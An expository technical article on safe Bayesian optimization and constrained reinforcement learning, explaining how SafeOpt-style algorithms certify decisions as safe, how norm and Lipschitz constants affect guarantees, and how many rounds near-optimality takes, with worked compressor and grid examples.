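# Guarantees for near-optimal safe decisions once rewards and safety constraints stop changing

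## The problem and what a guarantee says

Safe exploration is the study of how to find a good decision by trying options whose rewards and safety are unknown beforehand, without trying any that are dangerous. It draws on statistics, control engineering and machine learning. Most of its results are theorems that, under stated conditions, a given procedure will almost certainly never break a safety limit and will find a near-optimal decision within a specified number of trials.

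For example, *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) models a station where three compressors run side by side, using a lot of power to push gas along a pipeline. The operator's *decision* is how much gas flows through each compressor. The *reward* is the negative of the power consumption, so using less power gives a higher reward. An acceptable decision must give each compressor enough flow to avoid surge, where gas can run backwards through the machine, but not so much that it chokes. It must also keep each compressor between its minimum and maximum speeds, and the three flows together must cover demand.

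The manufacturer supplies charts, but the operator does not know exactly where these limits lie. Estimating them during operation would require measurements near the edge of the operating area, which may be unsafe. Demand and pressures also change over time, and wear raises each machine's power consumption.

A *safety function* measures how far a decision is inside or outside a limit. If the flow x₁ through one compressor must be at least L, the safety function is x₁ − L. If the flow must also be at most U, a second safety function is U − x₁. A decision is safe when every safety function is at or above its *threshold*, which is zero here. Using zero loses no generality because any constraint function can be shifted by a constant, as Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig note in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). Lower and upper limits for three compressors give six safety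 functions, and demand gives a seventh. Sensors add *noise*, a random error in each reading, so a single reading slightly above zero is weak evidence of safety. In the model, the operator starts with a grid of 216,000 triples, of which one, an even split of the demand, is known to be safe.

### The fixed problem

Without the drift and the machinery, the problem is to

maximize f(x) subject to c_i(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, m,

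where x ranges over a set of possible decisions, f is the reward and c_1 to c_m are the safety functions. If the learner knew f and the c_i, this would be ordinary constrained optimization: cross out the unsafe decisions and search the rest. Here it knows neither. It can only choose an x, apply it, and read off noisy values of f(x) and of each c_i(x), one *round* after another, while staying inside a region whose boundary it has yet to find. Plenty of methods for constrained optimization are free of that last burden. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention one by Gelbart and coauthors from 2014 that may test unsafe decisions on the way, because a broken constraint there is a bad answer and not an accident.

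*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), one of the first papers on the problem, studies a simpler version in which reward and safety are the same function, which must stay above a threshold. One of its applications is choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. In robotics, a single function often can't represent both reward and safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a controller that reacts strongly to errors. The robot follows its path closely on average but can still overshoot and break its input limits. A high reward is then no evidence of safety, so the learner has to measure the two separately.

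Before the first round, the learner needs an *initial safe set*, S0, of decisions already known to be safe, perhaps from a simulation, though their rewards may be low. It also needs a reason to think that similar decisions have similar effects, since otherwise a measurement at one x would carry no information about any other. Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without such assumptions. The *safe set* at a later round consists of the decisions that the learner can certify as safe from these assumptions and the data so far.

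The problem is *stationary* if f and every c_i are the same in each round (or, where rewards and costs are random, if their distributions are). A stationary problem can still have noise, in which case two measurements at the same x will differ even though f(x) has not changed. Many systems are stationary only for a while, so Li and colleagues define the property on an interval of time. In a stationary problem, old measurements remain as useful as new ones. If the learner averages n measurements at the same x, with independent noise, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If f is drifting, the early measurements describe a function that no longer applies, and averaging more of them may not help.

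### Decisions that change the situation

In the compressor model, trying a poor triple now does not change what the operator can try next, but driving a robot into a ditch does change what it can do next. The standard model for such cases is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the system is in some *state*, such as the position of a vehicle or the health of a patient. The learner picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the odds of taking each one. The process often runs in *episodes* of H steps, starting over after each one.

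A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost to each step. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. The whole policy corresponds to x in the compressor example.

The word "stationary" is ambiguous for episodic processes, because they can change from step to step within an episode or from one episode to the next. A process without episodes has only one measure of time, and *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a stationary MDP as one whose distribution of next states and rewards stays the same over time. For episodic processes, Chen and colleagues use "nonstationary" for dynamics that may differ between one step of an episode and the next. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) use the word the same way in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity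 for Online Constrained MDPs*, where the CMDP is "non-stationary" even though every episode follows the same laws. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) instead uses it for a sequence of MDPs, each stationary in itself, that changes between episodes.

For a guarantee, "stationary" should mean alike from one episode to the next. Traffic in a town differs between eight o'clock and noon, but last week's observations are still good as long as every day follows the same pattern. "Step-dependent" is a safer name for dynamics that vary within an episode.

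Step-dependent dynamics still increase the number of episodes needed, because the learner has to estimate H sets of transition probabilities instead of one. With S states and A actions, finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes when the dynamics depend on the step. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) gives a corresponding lower bound on the order of SAH²/ε² when the dynamics are the same at every step. Two theorems that differ by a factor of H may therefore describe equally good methods. Chen and colleagues caution that, for this reason, their bound for one well-known algorithm differs from the original in its dependence on H.

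### What "safe" can mean

The strictest common requirement is that every decision made while learning be safe. Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, meets this requirement with high probability. The compressor needs this guarantee because a surge on the third day, while the operator is still learning, does as much damage as one after learning has ended.

A weaker requirement applies only to the decision the learner finally returns, so the learner may break limits while learning, for instance in a simulator. Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions: *strict feasibility*, where the returned policy must keep its expected cost within the limit, and *relaxed feasibility*, where the expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε.

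One can also ask that violations during learning be small in total, but the total depends on how they are counted. Liu and colleagues sum expected cost minus the limit over all episodes, then replace a negative sum with zero, so an episode under the limit can offset one above it. With a limit of 5, five episodes at expected cost 7 and five at expected cost 3 give a total violation of zero, whereas counting only the excesses gives 10.

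Safety constraints also differ in which quantity they limit. A CMDP limits the total cost averaged over random outcomes. A policy that has a total cost of 0 on half its runs and 2 on the other half has an expected cost of 1, so it satisfies an expected limit of 1 even though it exceeds 1 on half its runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter form, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability one. Other problems limit every step, such as by setting a maximum dose each time a patient receives a drug. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), these limits are significantly harder to handle because the policy must stay in the safe region at every step, regardless of random outcomes. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with problems where these stricter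 kinds of constraints must also hold during training.

The "zero violation" that Liu and colleagues prove under strict feasibility applies to the average cost of the final policy. Single episodes can still exceed the limit, and earlier policies can be unsafe. That guarantee may be adequate for a monthly budget, but it would not be adequate for surge.

### Finding a good decision once, or earning well throughout

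An operator who will run the station for years at whatever setting the tuning produces cares mostly about that setting. The natural measure is *sample complexity*, the number of samples or episodes that suffices, or that any method needs, to return an ε-optimal decision with high probability. A decision is ε-optimal if its reward is within ε of the best in a stated comparison set. If the power bill during tuning also matters, the measure is *regret*, the total reward lost during tuning relative to what a benchmark decision or policy would have earned in the same rounds.

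This choice does not depend on which meaning of "safe" is used. SafeOpt keeps every trial safe and looks for one good decision. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) also requires safety at every stage of learning, but aims for low regret.

A regret bound can yield a sample complexity. Suppose the regret after K episodes is at most C√K. The average loss per episode is then at most C/√K, which falls below ε once K exceeds C²/ε². A policy drawn at random from the K policies used is therefore ε-optimal on average. Chen and colleagues use this conversion.

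Going the other way works less well, as *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows. The paper considers PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, which cap the number of episodes in which the learner falls more than ε short of the optimum. An algorithm can satisfy such a cap and still lose ε/2 in every episode forever. Many algorithms do something like this by design, because they stop learning once they reach accuracy ε. Regret is a sum of losses, so it can be the same for a few disasters as for many small losses. In the paper's medical example, a method with an optimal regret bound could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients.

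Dann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee, on every problem, both a finite cap of this kind for small enough ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The argument needs only two slot machines, which pay out with probability 1/2 + ε and 1/2. Suppose that, with high probability, an algorithm stops playing the worse machine after finitely many tries. A machine that pays out with probability 1/2 + 2ε could, by bad luck, have produced the same results. The algorithm would then have permanently stopped playing the better machine, losing ε in every later round. This has a small but positive probability, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm can achieve both guarantees if the regret bound only has to hold with high probability, and the paper includes one that does.

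### The parts of a guarantee

Any guarantee about such a learner has four parts: the assumptions, the failure probability, the benchmark and the time frame. A reader who overlooks one of them can easily think a theorem proves more than it does. The main theorem for SafeOpt is a convenient example.

The guarantee assumes that the unknown function is smooth, with known bounds on its steepness and complexity, that the noise is bounded and averages to zero, and that S0 is non-empty and safe. Someone has to give the algorithm the steepness bound as an input.

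The *failure probability*, δ, is the chance that the guarantee does not hold. A single δ covers safety and near-optimality together, over all rounds. The only randomness is in the noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who extend the theorem to several safety functions, note that an adversary could choose those functions within the assumed bounds. Setting δ to 0.01 therefore means a one percent chance of an accident at a real plant only if the assumptions are true. If the real function is steeper than the bound, the theorem gives no probability of an accident.

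A near-optimality guarantee compares the learner's decision with a *benchmark*. For SafeOpt, the benchmark is the best decision in the *reachable safe set*, which contains every decision that could be certified as safe by expanding step by step from S0 with a given measurement error. If the cheapest triple of flows is safe but lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, a learner that settles for the best triple on S0's side of the band can still be ε-optimal by this standard. This limitation is hard to avoid, because no algorithm restricted to that measurement accuracy could certify anything outside the set, as Sui and colleagues observe. Liu and colleagues can use a more ambitious benchmark, the best of all policies that satisfy the cost limit, but they do not require every policy tried during learning to be safe.

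The *clock* specifies by when a conclusion holds and for how long. SafeOpt's trials are safe from round 1 onwards. From some finite round t* onwards, the decision it would recommend, which may differ from the one it is trying, is ε-optimal. For the drifting problem, Li and colleagues prove that safety holds at all times, whether or not the functions are changing. Their near-optimality result applies only once the reward and safety functions stop changing. It guarantees a near-optimal recommendation at some round up to a deadline k*, but does not identify that round or cover later ones.

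## Certifying that a decision is safe

A learner has to certify an untried decision by using measurements of other decisions to compute a lower limit on the safety function there. SafeOpt first uses a statistical model, the Gaussian process, to compute an interval that should contain the safety function's value at each decision. It then uses the lower end of that interval and a known limit on the function's steepness to compute lower limits for nearby decisions.

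### The interval

A *Gaussian process* treats the values of an unknown function as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. The *kernel*, k(x, x′), sets how closely the function's values at two decisions are related. A common choice is exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between the decisions and w is the *length scale*. This kernel equals 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three.

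Before any data, the model has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere. After n noisy readings, listed in a vector y, the *posterior* mean and standard deviation are given by

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_noise² I)⁻¹ y

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_noise² I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the table of kernel values between the measured decisions, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of them. Suppose the learner has a single reading of 1, with a noise level of 0.1. At the measured decision, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.10. One length scale away, they are 0.60 and 0.80. Three length scales away, they are 0.01 and 1.00, so the reading provides almost no information there.

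If the safety function were drawn from this distribution, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean would contain its value at any one decision about 95 percent of the time. SafeOpt's theory instead treats the function as fixed and only the noise as random, and it requires every interval to be right at once, for all decisions and all rounds. If 100 independent intervals were each right with probability 0.99, all of them would be right only 37 percent of the time. The learner also picks decisions because their lower bounds look good, which favours decisions whose bounds are too high.

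The theory therefore uses the interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x), with

√β = B + σ_noise √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Li and colleagues give this formula for problems with several safety functions. With this formula, the intervals for the reward and all the safety functions hold jointly in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

The constant B is an upper bound on the *norm* of the unknown function. The norm is defined on the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different decisions, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single bump of height 3 has norm 3, and a function of the same height that rises and falls quickly has a larger norm. B accounts for how the function might vary between the measured decisions, and without noise √β equals B.

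The second term allows for noise. The information gain γ is the most that the measurements so far could reveal about the function, and it grows with the number of measurements and with the variety of shapes the kernel permits. With a more flexible model, noise is easier to mistake for signal. The failure probability δ appears only inside a logarithm, so requiring more confidence raises the multiplier √β only slightly. With B = 2, a noise level of 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, √β is 2.56. Cutting δ to 0.0001 raises it to 2.64, while doubling B instead raises it to 4.56.

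The original interval was far wider. Sui and colleagues used β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ) in round t, where B bounds the squared norm. For the same function, with γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier √β is about 990 in round 10. An interval this wide is useless in practice, which helps explain why people who implemented the algorithm replaced the multiplier with a small constant.

### From one decision to its neighbours

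A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if its values at two decisions never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Write l(x) for the lower end of the interval at x. If x is already certified, the learner can certify x′ when

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

Suppose decisions lie on a grid with spacing 0.1, and L = 2. If the posterior mean at a certified decision x is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the multiplier of 2.56 gives an l(x) of about 0.5. The safety function must then be at least 0.3 one step away and at least 0.1 two steps away, but it could be as low as −0.1 three steps away. The certificate therefore covers decisions within 0.25 of x, which includes two grid points on each side.

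The learner can now measure one of those new points. If the point's lower bound is then 0.7, the certificate reaches a further 0.35, or three more steps. If the bound is only 0.15, the reach is 0.075, which is less than one step, and the safe set stops growing from there unless more measurements raise the bound. Because the function does not change, the learner can keep the highest lower bound it has computed for each decision, so the safe set never shrinks. With several safety functions, x′ needs a certificate for each one, but the certificates can come from different neighbours.

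A more direct test is to certify x′ whenever its own lower bound l(x′) is at least zero. Sui and colleagues note that a variant of their theorem still holds when the learner uses both tests, but with a worse bound on the number of samples. They add that the direct test alone is enough in practice. Many implementations in robotics use only this test and so don't need L. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization*, do the same for the settings of a safety controller.

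The safety guarantee still holds when L is dropped in this way, because B already limits how steep the function can be. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces L · d(x, x′) with B times a distance computed from the kernel. For the kernel above, this product is at most (B/w) · d(x, x′), so if the function's norm is at most 2 and the length scale is 1, its Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The guarantee fails if B is too small, whichever test the learner uses.

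### Why every certified decision is safe

The proof is short. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value, for all safety functions, decisions and rounds. Suppose that this is so, and that the learner has certified x′ from x. For each safety function c, with x the neighbour used for c,

c(x′) ≥ c(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because the interval contains the true value, and the third is the test the learner applied. With the direct test, safety follows from c(x′) ≥ l(x′) ≥ 0. Decisions in S0 are safe by assumption, and the learner tries only decisions in the safe set, so every trial is safe, however long the run.

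The proof does not depend on the reward or on how the learner chooses among certified decisions. The learner could choose at random, or always pick the worst, and still be safe. SafeOpt's selection rule, which balances expanding the safe set against improving the reward, matters only for near-optimality.

### The initial safe set

If S0 is empty, the safe set stays empty. The Lipschitz test needs a certified x to start from, and the direct test can't provide one. Before any data, the mean is zero everywhere and the standard deviation is positive, so every lower bound is negative. Using a positive starting mean would certify some decisions, but that amounts to assuming they are safe.

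In many applications S0 is whatever the operator does now. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune the tilt and beam width of mobile phone antennas while keeping enough users covered. Testing one new setting on a real network can take a day, but experts already know some safe settings from current practice. Castell Blasco and Bouton warn that if this set is small or badly placed, the search may take much longer or get stuck at a local optimum.

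Their remedy is to find another antenna that has behaved similarly and add ten of its data points to the model before starting. In one simulated example, this produced three separate safe regions, whereas a learner starting from one setting would normally have only one. This is a sensible way to save days of testing, but the guarantee now also depends on how similar the two antennas are. The added points are measurements of a different function, and δ does not include the chance that the antennas are less alike than they seemed.

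### The norm bound

B is the hardest constant to justify. An engineer may have a good idea of how fast a temperature or a flow can change, but not of how large a norm in an RKHS is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known ways of expressing this norm and finds none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases.

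Practitioners usually ignore the formula. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that fix the multiplier at 2, 3 or 4, and they know of none before theirs that used a theoretically valid value. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3. The formula always gives a multiplier of at least B, so the theorem does not support a multiplier of 2 for any function with a norm above 2.

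Fiedler and colleagues tested what this does. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With the multiplier fixed at 2, the function left its interval somewhere in 27 percent of cases on average, with large differences between functions. (They took the measurements from only a quarter of the range on which they checked the intervals, so this partly tests extrapolation.) They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function:

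| How the multiplier was set | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From a valid formula, δ = 0.01, with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| From the same formula, δ = 0.01, with the true norm | 0 |

A valid guarantee with δ = 0.01 would allow about 100 unsafe runs. The middle row is more worrying because that learner's only departure from the theory was a wrong guess of the norm. The results show that the failure is more than a technicality, though the percentages won't carry over to a real plant because they come from one artificial function.

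Practitioners can reply that small constants have worked. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* lists successful uses on quadrotors, drive systems and a walking robot, and describes the resulting behaviour as usefully "cautious", though it also mentions a case where badly chosen kernel settings led to safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant can be a good heuristic, but they object that finding the right one by trial and error means having the accidents the method is supposed to prevent. That objection seems right where a single failure is unacceptable. If a crash means only an afternoon of repairs, a constant of 3 may be reasonable.

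A very large B makes it harder to certify new decisions. In the grid example, B = 2 gave a lower bound of 0.5 and certified two new points on each side. With B = 4 and the same data, the lower bound drops to about 0.3, which certifies only one new point on each side. With B = 8, the bound is below zero and certifies no new points. More measurements at the same decision would narrow the interval, but a learner that can take only a limited number of them may never leave S0.

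The learner also can't measure the norm directly. A computer can find the smallest-norm function that passes exactly through a finite set of data points. The true function's norm is at least that large, but it could be much larger if the function has a narrow spike between the points. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) estimate the true norm by tracking how the smallest norm grows as the data become denser, and extrapolating. For some common kernels, though not the one used above, there is a theory of how this growth should level off if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The method needs noise-free readings across the whole domain, including any unsafe parts. It suits functions that someone can compute safely offline, but it doesn't help an operator who can learn about surge only by approaching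 it.

### Relying on steepness alone

If L is easier to defend than B, one option is to make safety depend only on L. Fiedler and colleagues do this in an algorithm called LoSBO. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound E, and certifies x′ from a single reading y at x when

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

The true value at x is at least y − E, so the value at x′ cannot be negative. This guarantee does not depend on probability, and a poorly fitted Gaussian process cannot make a trial unsafe because the model now only guides the search. With L = 2, a reading of 0.75 and E = 0.1, the certificate covers decisions within distance 0.325 of x.

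Averaging many readings does not improve this certificate, because it uses them one at a time. It allows for an error of E in each reading, even if most errors are far smaller. SafeOpt's proof of near-optimality no longer applies, because it depends on the model and the safety test working together. The algorithm explored well in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, but they suspect it would fail to explore properly on some functions.

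L must still be estimated. In their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues estimated it from the slopes of random functions drawn from the same Gaussian process as the test functions. Nobody can do this for a real machine. Statistical methods can estimate L from data, but the data must come from trials that are already safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* suggests a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. Estimating L is better than guessing a norm, mainly because an engineer can argue about a rate of change and check it against experience.

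### Estimating the constants, or doing without them

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to spare users from choosing either constant. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 method estimates B during the run. In each round it generates random functions that fit the data so far, computes their norms and uses one near the top of the range as its estimate. The guarantee has two levels of probability because the random functions might be an unlucky sample. The formula requires only 64 functions for 99 percent confidence that the chance of underestimating the norm is at most 10 percent.

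That number is so small because the method assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the simulated ones. If the real safety function has a sharp drop unlike any in the simulated functions, the estimate can be too low, and the data may not reveal it. It replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution, which may be easier to make well. The method was used to tune a real inverted pendulum.

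A later method, from Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues' *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), needs neither B nor L. It again generates random functions consistent with the data, then uses their lowest and highest values at each decision as the interval. This can handle functions with jumps, which the Lipschitz test cannot. The true function must again come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so if each round's intervals fail with probability 0.01, they are only guaranteed to all hold over twenty rounds with probability at least 0.8. One run of 20 trials on a single real pendulum had no safety violations, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

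*Conformal* methods assume nothing about the shape of the safety function, but they allow some unsafe trials. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) let the user set a tolerated rate of unsafe trials, α > 0. The algorithm keeps a running score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. A higher score increases the multiplier and shrinks the safe set. When the score reaches 1, the multiplier becomes infinite and only S0 is left, so the next trial is certain to be safe. This keeps the score bounded, which limits the number of unsafe trials. If the learner observes safety without noise, the share of unsafe trials over the run is at most α for any safety function. With noise, this holds with probability 1 − δ.

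With α = 0.05 and 100 trials, up to five trials can be unsafe, and the theorem does not limit how unsafe they are. That is a good tradeoff for film recommendations, but for a compressor it would mean up to five surges.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the idea to medicine, where a new treatment is acceptable only if the patient does not end up much worse than under standard care. Nobody observes how the same patient would have done under standard care, so the algorithm uses earlier patients to estimate an upper limit for that outcome and compares the new result with the limit. In the paper's example of a blood pressure trial, α is 0.01, so if the trial treated 1,000 patients one after another, up to ten could do worse than the agreed tolerance. The method still needs a non-empty S0, and its usual fallback is the standard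 treatment.

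## Finding a near-optimal decision when nothing changes

The learner uses certificates to determine which decisions it may try, but it still needs a way to choose among them. SafeOpt has a rule for this choice, and Sui and colleagues prove an upper limit on how long SafeOpt takes to find a near-optimal decision.

### One round of SafeOpt

At the start of a round, the learner has an interval for the reward and for each safety function at every certified decision. From these it picks out two groups:

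- *Potential maximizers* are certified decisions whose upper reward bound is at least as high as the best lower reward bound. Any other certified decision is worse than one the learner already has.
- *Expanders* are certified decisions that might help to certify a new one. A decision x qualifies if some uncertified x′ would pass the Lipschitz test with the upper safety bound u(x) in place of the lower one, so that u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

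The learner then measures the member with the widest reward or safety interval across both groups. It adds the readings to its data and recomputes the intervals, the safe set and both groups.

Suppose that decisions A to F lie 0.1 apart along a line, that L = 2, and that the learner has certified all except F.

| Decision | Reward interval | Safety interval | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 | neither |
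| B | 0.4 to 0.55 | 0.6 to 0.75 | neither |
| C | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.58 | potential maximizer |
| D | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.5 | both |
| E | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 | expander |

C has the highest lower reward bound, 0.6, and only C and D could have a reward that high. F can be certified if the safety value is at least 0.2 at E or 0.4 at D, and the upper safety bounds at both allow this. E has the widest interval, with a width of 0.6, so the learner measures E. If E's safety interval shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.5, F passes the test, because 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 is positive.

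E's reward is at most 0.5, so a learner that chooses decisions only for their reward would never measure E and might never discover F. Sui and colleagues tested such a learner, Safe-UCB, which always picks the certified decision with the highest upper reward bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points each, it did worse on average than SafeOpt because it sometimes failed to expand past low-reward decisions at the edge of the safe set. On data from film ratings and spinal stimulation in rats, the two performed about equally well. Measuring expanders helps most when the safe set has to grow through low-reward decisions to reach high-reward ones.

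If someone stops the learner, it recommends the certified decision with the highest *lower* reward bound. In the table, this is C, which is worth at least 0.6, even though D might be worth 0.9. The 2026 methods of Avery and colleagues and of Tokmak and colleagues both still choose from SafeOpt's two groups.

### What the learner can reach

The benchmark for the theorem is the best decision in the reachable safe set. To define this set, suppose that the learner knew each safety function to within ε on some set S of safe decisions. In one step it could expand S to

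R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : for every i there is an x′ in S with c_i(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0}.

Applying R_ε to S0 repeatedly produces larger sets until nothing new passes the test. The result is the reachable safe set, R̄_ε(S0). It depends on the true safety functions, so the learner can't compute it in advance.

For example, suppose another line of decisions is spaced 0.1 apart, again with L = 2. Their true safety values are 0.44, 0.40, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.60, and S0 contains only the first. With ε = 0.1, the first decision certifies the second, which certifies the third. Certifying the next decision requires a margin of 0.2, but the third has only 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.17, so expansion stops there. With ε = 0.05, the third has a margin of 0.22, which is enough to certify the fourth, and the fourth then certifies the fifth.

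All five decisions are safe in both cases. Only a learner with accurate measurements can get past the third decision. If the highest rewards lie beyond it, the benchmark with ε = 0.1 excludes them.

### The theorem

Write x̂_k for the recommendation in round k. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and in some round k ≤ k*

f(x̂_k) ≥ max f(x) over R̄_ε(S0), minus ε.

The deadline k* is the smallest whole number for which

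k* / (β γ) ≥ b₁ (|R̄_0(S0)| + 1) / ε², with b₁ = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ_noise²).

Here |R̄_0(S0)| is the number of decisions that a learner with perfect measurements could reach, and √β is the interval's multiplier. Both β and γ take their values at round k*, so k* appears on both sides. In the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the learner measures every function in every round. For the compressor station, with one reward and seven safety functions, γ would therefore cover eight readings per round.

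If β and γ grew too fast, no k* would satisfy the condition. This can't happen on a finite set of decisions, because γ eventually grows only logarithmically with the number of readings.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that in a stationary problem, the recommendation also stays near-optimal after round k*. The learner's lower bounds never decrease, so the reward it can guarantee never decreases either.

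### Why it holds

The proof assumes that every interval contains the true value, which has probability at least 1 − δ. It then goes in three steps.

**Uncertainty falls because readings can supply only a limited amount of information about the function.** A reading at a decision with posterior standard deviation s supplies ½ ln(1 + s²/σ_noise²) units of information. The total can't exceed γ, so the learner can't keep measuring decisions with wide intervals indefinitely. As long as the safe set stays the same, decisions can leave the two groups but none can join, so their widest interval never gets wider. After N rounds, its width is at most √(b₁βγ/N), which is no more than ε once N reaches b₁βγ/ε².

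**Within each block of N rounds, the safe set grows or has converged.** Suppose the safe set still lacks part of R̄_ε(S0). Then there is an uncertified x such that, for each safety function c, some certified z satisfies c(z) − ε − L · d(x, z) ≥ 0. The upper bound at z is at least c(z), so z is an expander, and after N rounds without growth its interval is at most ε wide. Its lower bound is then at least c(z) − ε, which is enough to certify x, so the safe set grows. It cannot grow beyond R̄_0(S0), and each growth adds at least one decision, so the number of blocks is at most about |R̄_0(S0)|.

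**After convergence, the learner can estimate the best safe reward to within ε.** Let x* be the best decision in the safe set. Its upper reward bound is at least f(x*), and no lower bound exceeds f(x*), so x* is a potential maximizer. Convergence means that every potential maximizer's interval is at most ε wide, so the lower bound of x* is at least f(x*) − ε. The recommended decision has the highest lower bound, so its true reward is also at least f(x*) − ε.

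SafeOpt itself never uses ε, but Sui and colleagues suggest stopping when no interval in either group is wider than ε. Strictly, the learner should also check that the safe set isn't about to grow, since the second step of the proof allows for one more expansion at that point.

### How many rounds

If the noise level is 0.1, B = 1, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1, 50 decisions are reachable and γ stays at 10, then √β is 1.53, β is 2.34 and b₁ is 1.73. One block lasts about 4,050 rounds, and 51 blocks last about 207,000. If each trial on a mobile network takes a day, as it can for Castell Blasco and Bouton, the 51 blocks would take more than 560 years.

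With the much wider interval from the 2015 paper, the same settings give roughly nine trillion rounds.

Real runs are much shorter. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two settings of a quadrotor's controller in 30 flights, none of them unsafe, and Sui and colleagues ran their synthetic tests for 100 rounds on a grid of 2,500 decisions. These runs are consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of rounds that is always enough, but they don't confirm it, because the quadrotor experiment fixed the multiplier at 2 and dropped the Lipschitz test.

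Much of the gap comes from the proof's method of counting rounds. With the numbers above, an interval wider than 0.1 means a standard deviation above 0.0327, so a reading there gives at least 0.051 units of information. A total of 10 units allows fewer than 200 such readings in the run. In any other round, all the intervals that matter are already narrow enough, so the safe set has either converged or will grow in the next round. It can grow at most 49 times, so the learner must finish within about 250 rounds in total.

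The theorem's figure is much larger for two reasons. Its proof bounds the logarithm with a crude inequality, which raises the count from 200 rounds to 4,050. The proof also restarts the count whenever the safe set grows, as though the earlier readings were lost, which multiplies the result by 51. If all 216,000 triples in the compressor model were reachable, this second factor would raise the bound to about 875 million rounds.

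Neither figure is a forecast, because γ won't stay at 10. Measuring a single decision 207,000 times would by itself supply 8.4 units of information. For a function with more detail, γ might be 30 after a few hundred rounds, and the shorter count would then be just under 900 rounds. The published formula also uses the most information that any set of readings could supply, which is usually more than the learner has gained. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the safety guarantee still holds if the multiplier uses the information gained so far instead.

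Halving ε to 0.05 multiplies the bound by four, to about 827,000 rounds, if γ stays fixed, because halving the error from noise usually takes four times as many readings. In practice γ and β also rise with the number of readings, so the factor is somewhat more than four. But the learner may gain more than 0.05 in reward, because a smaller ε also enlarges the reachable set. In the narrow-pass example, halving ε adds two decisions to the comparison, and either could be far better than the first three.

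### Bounds without the extra factors

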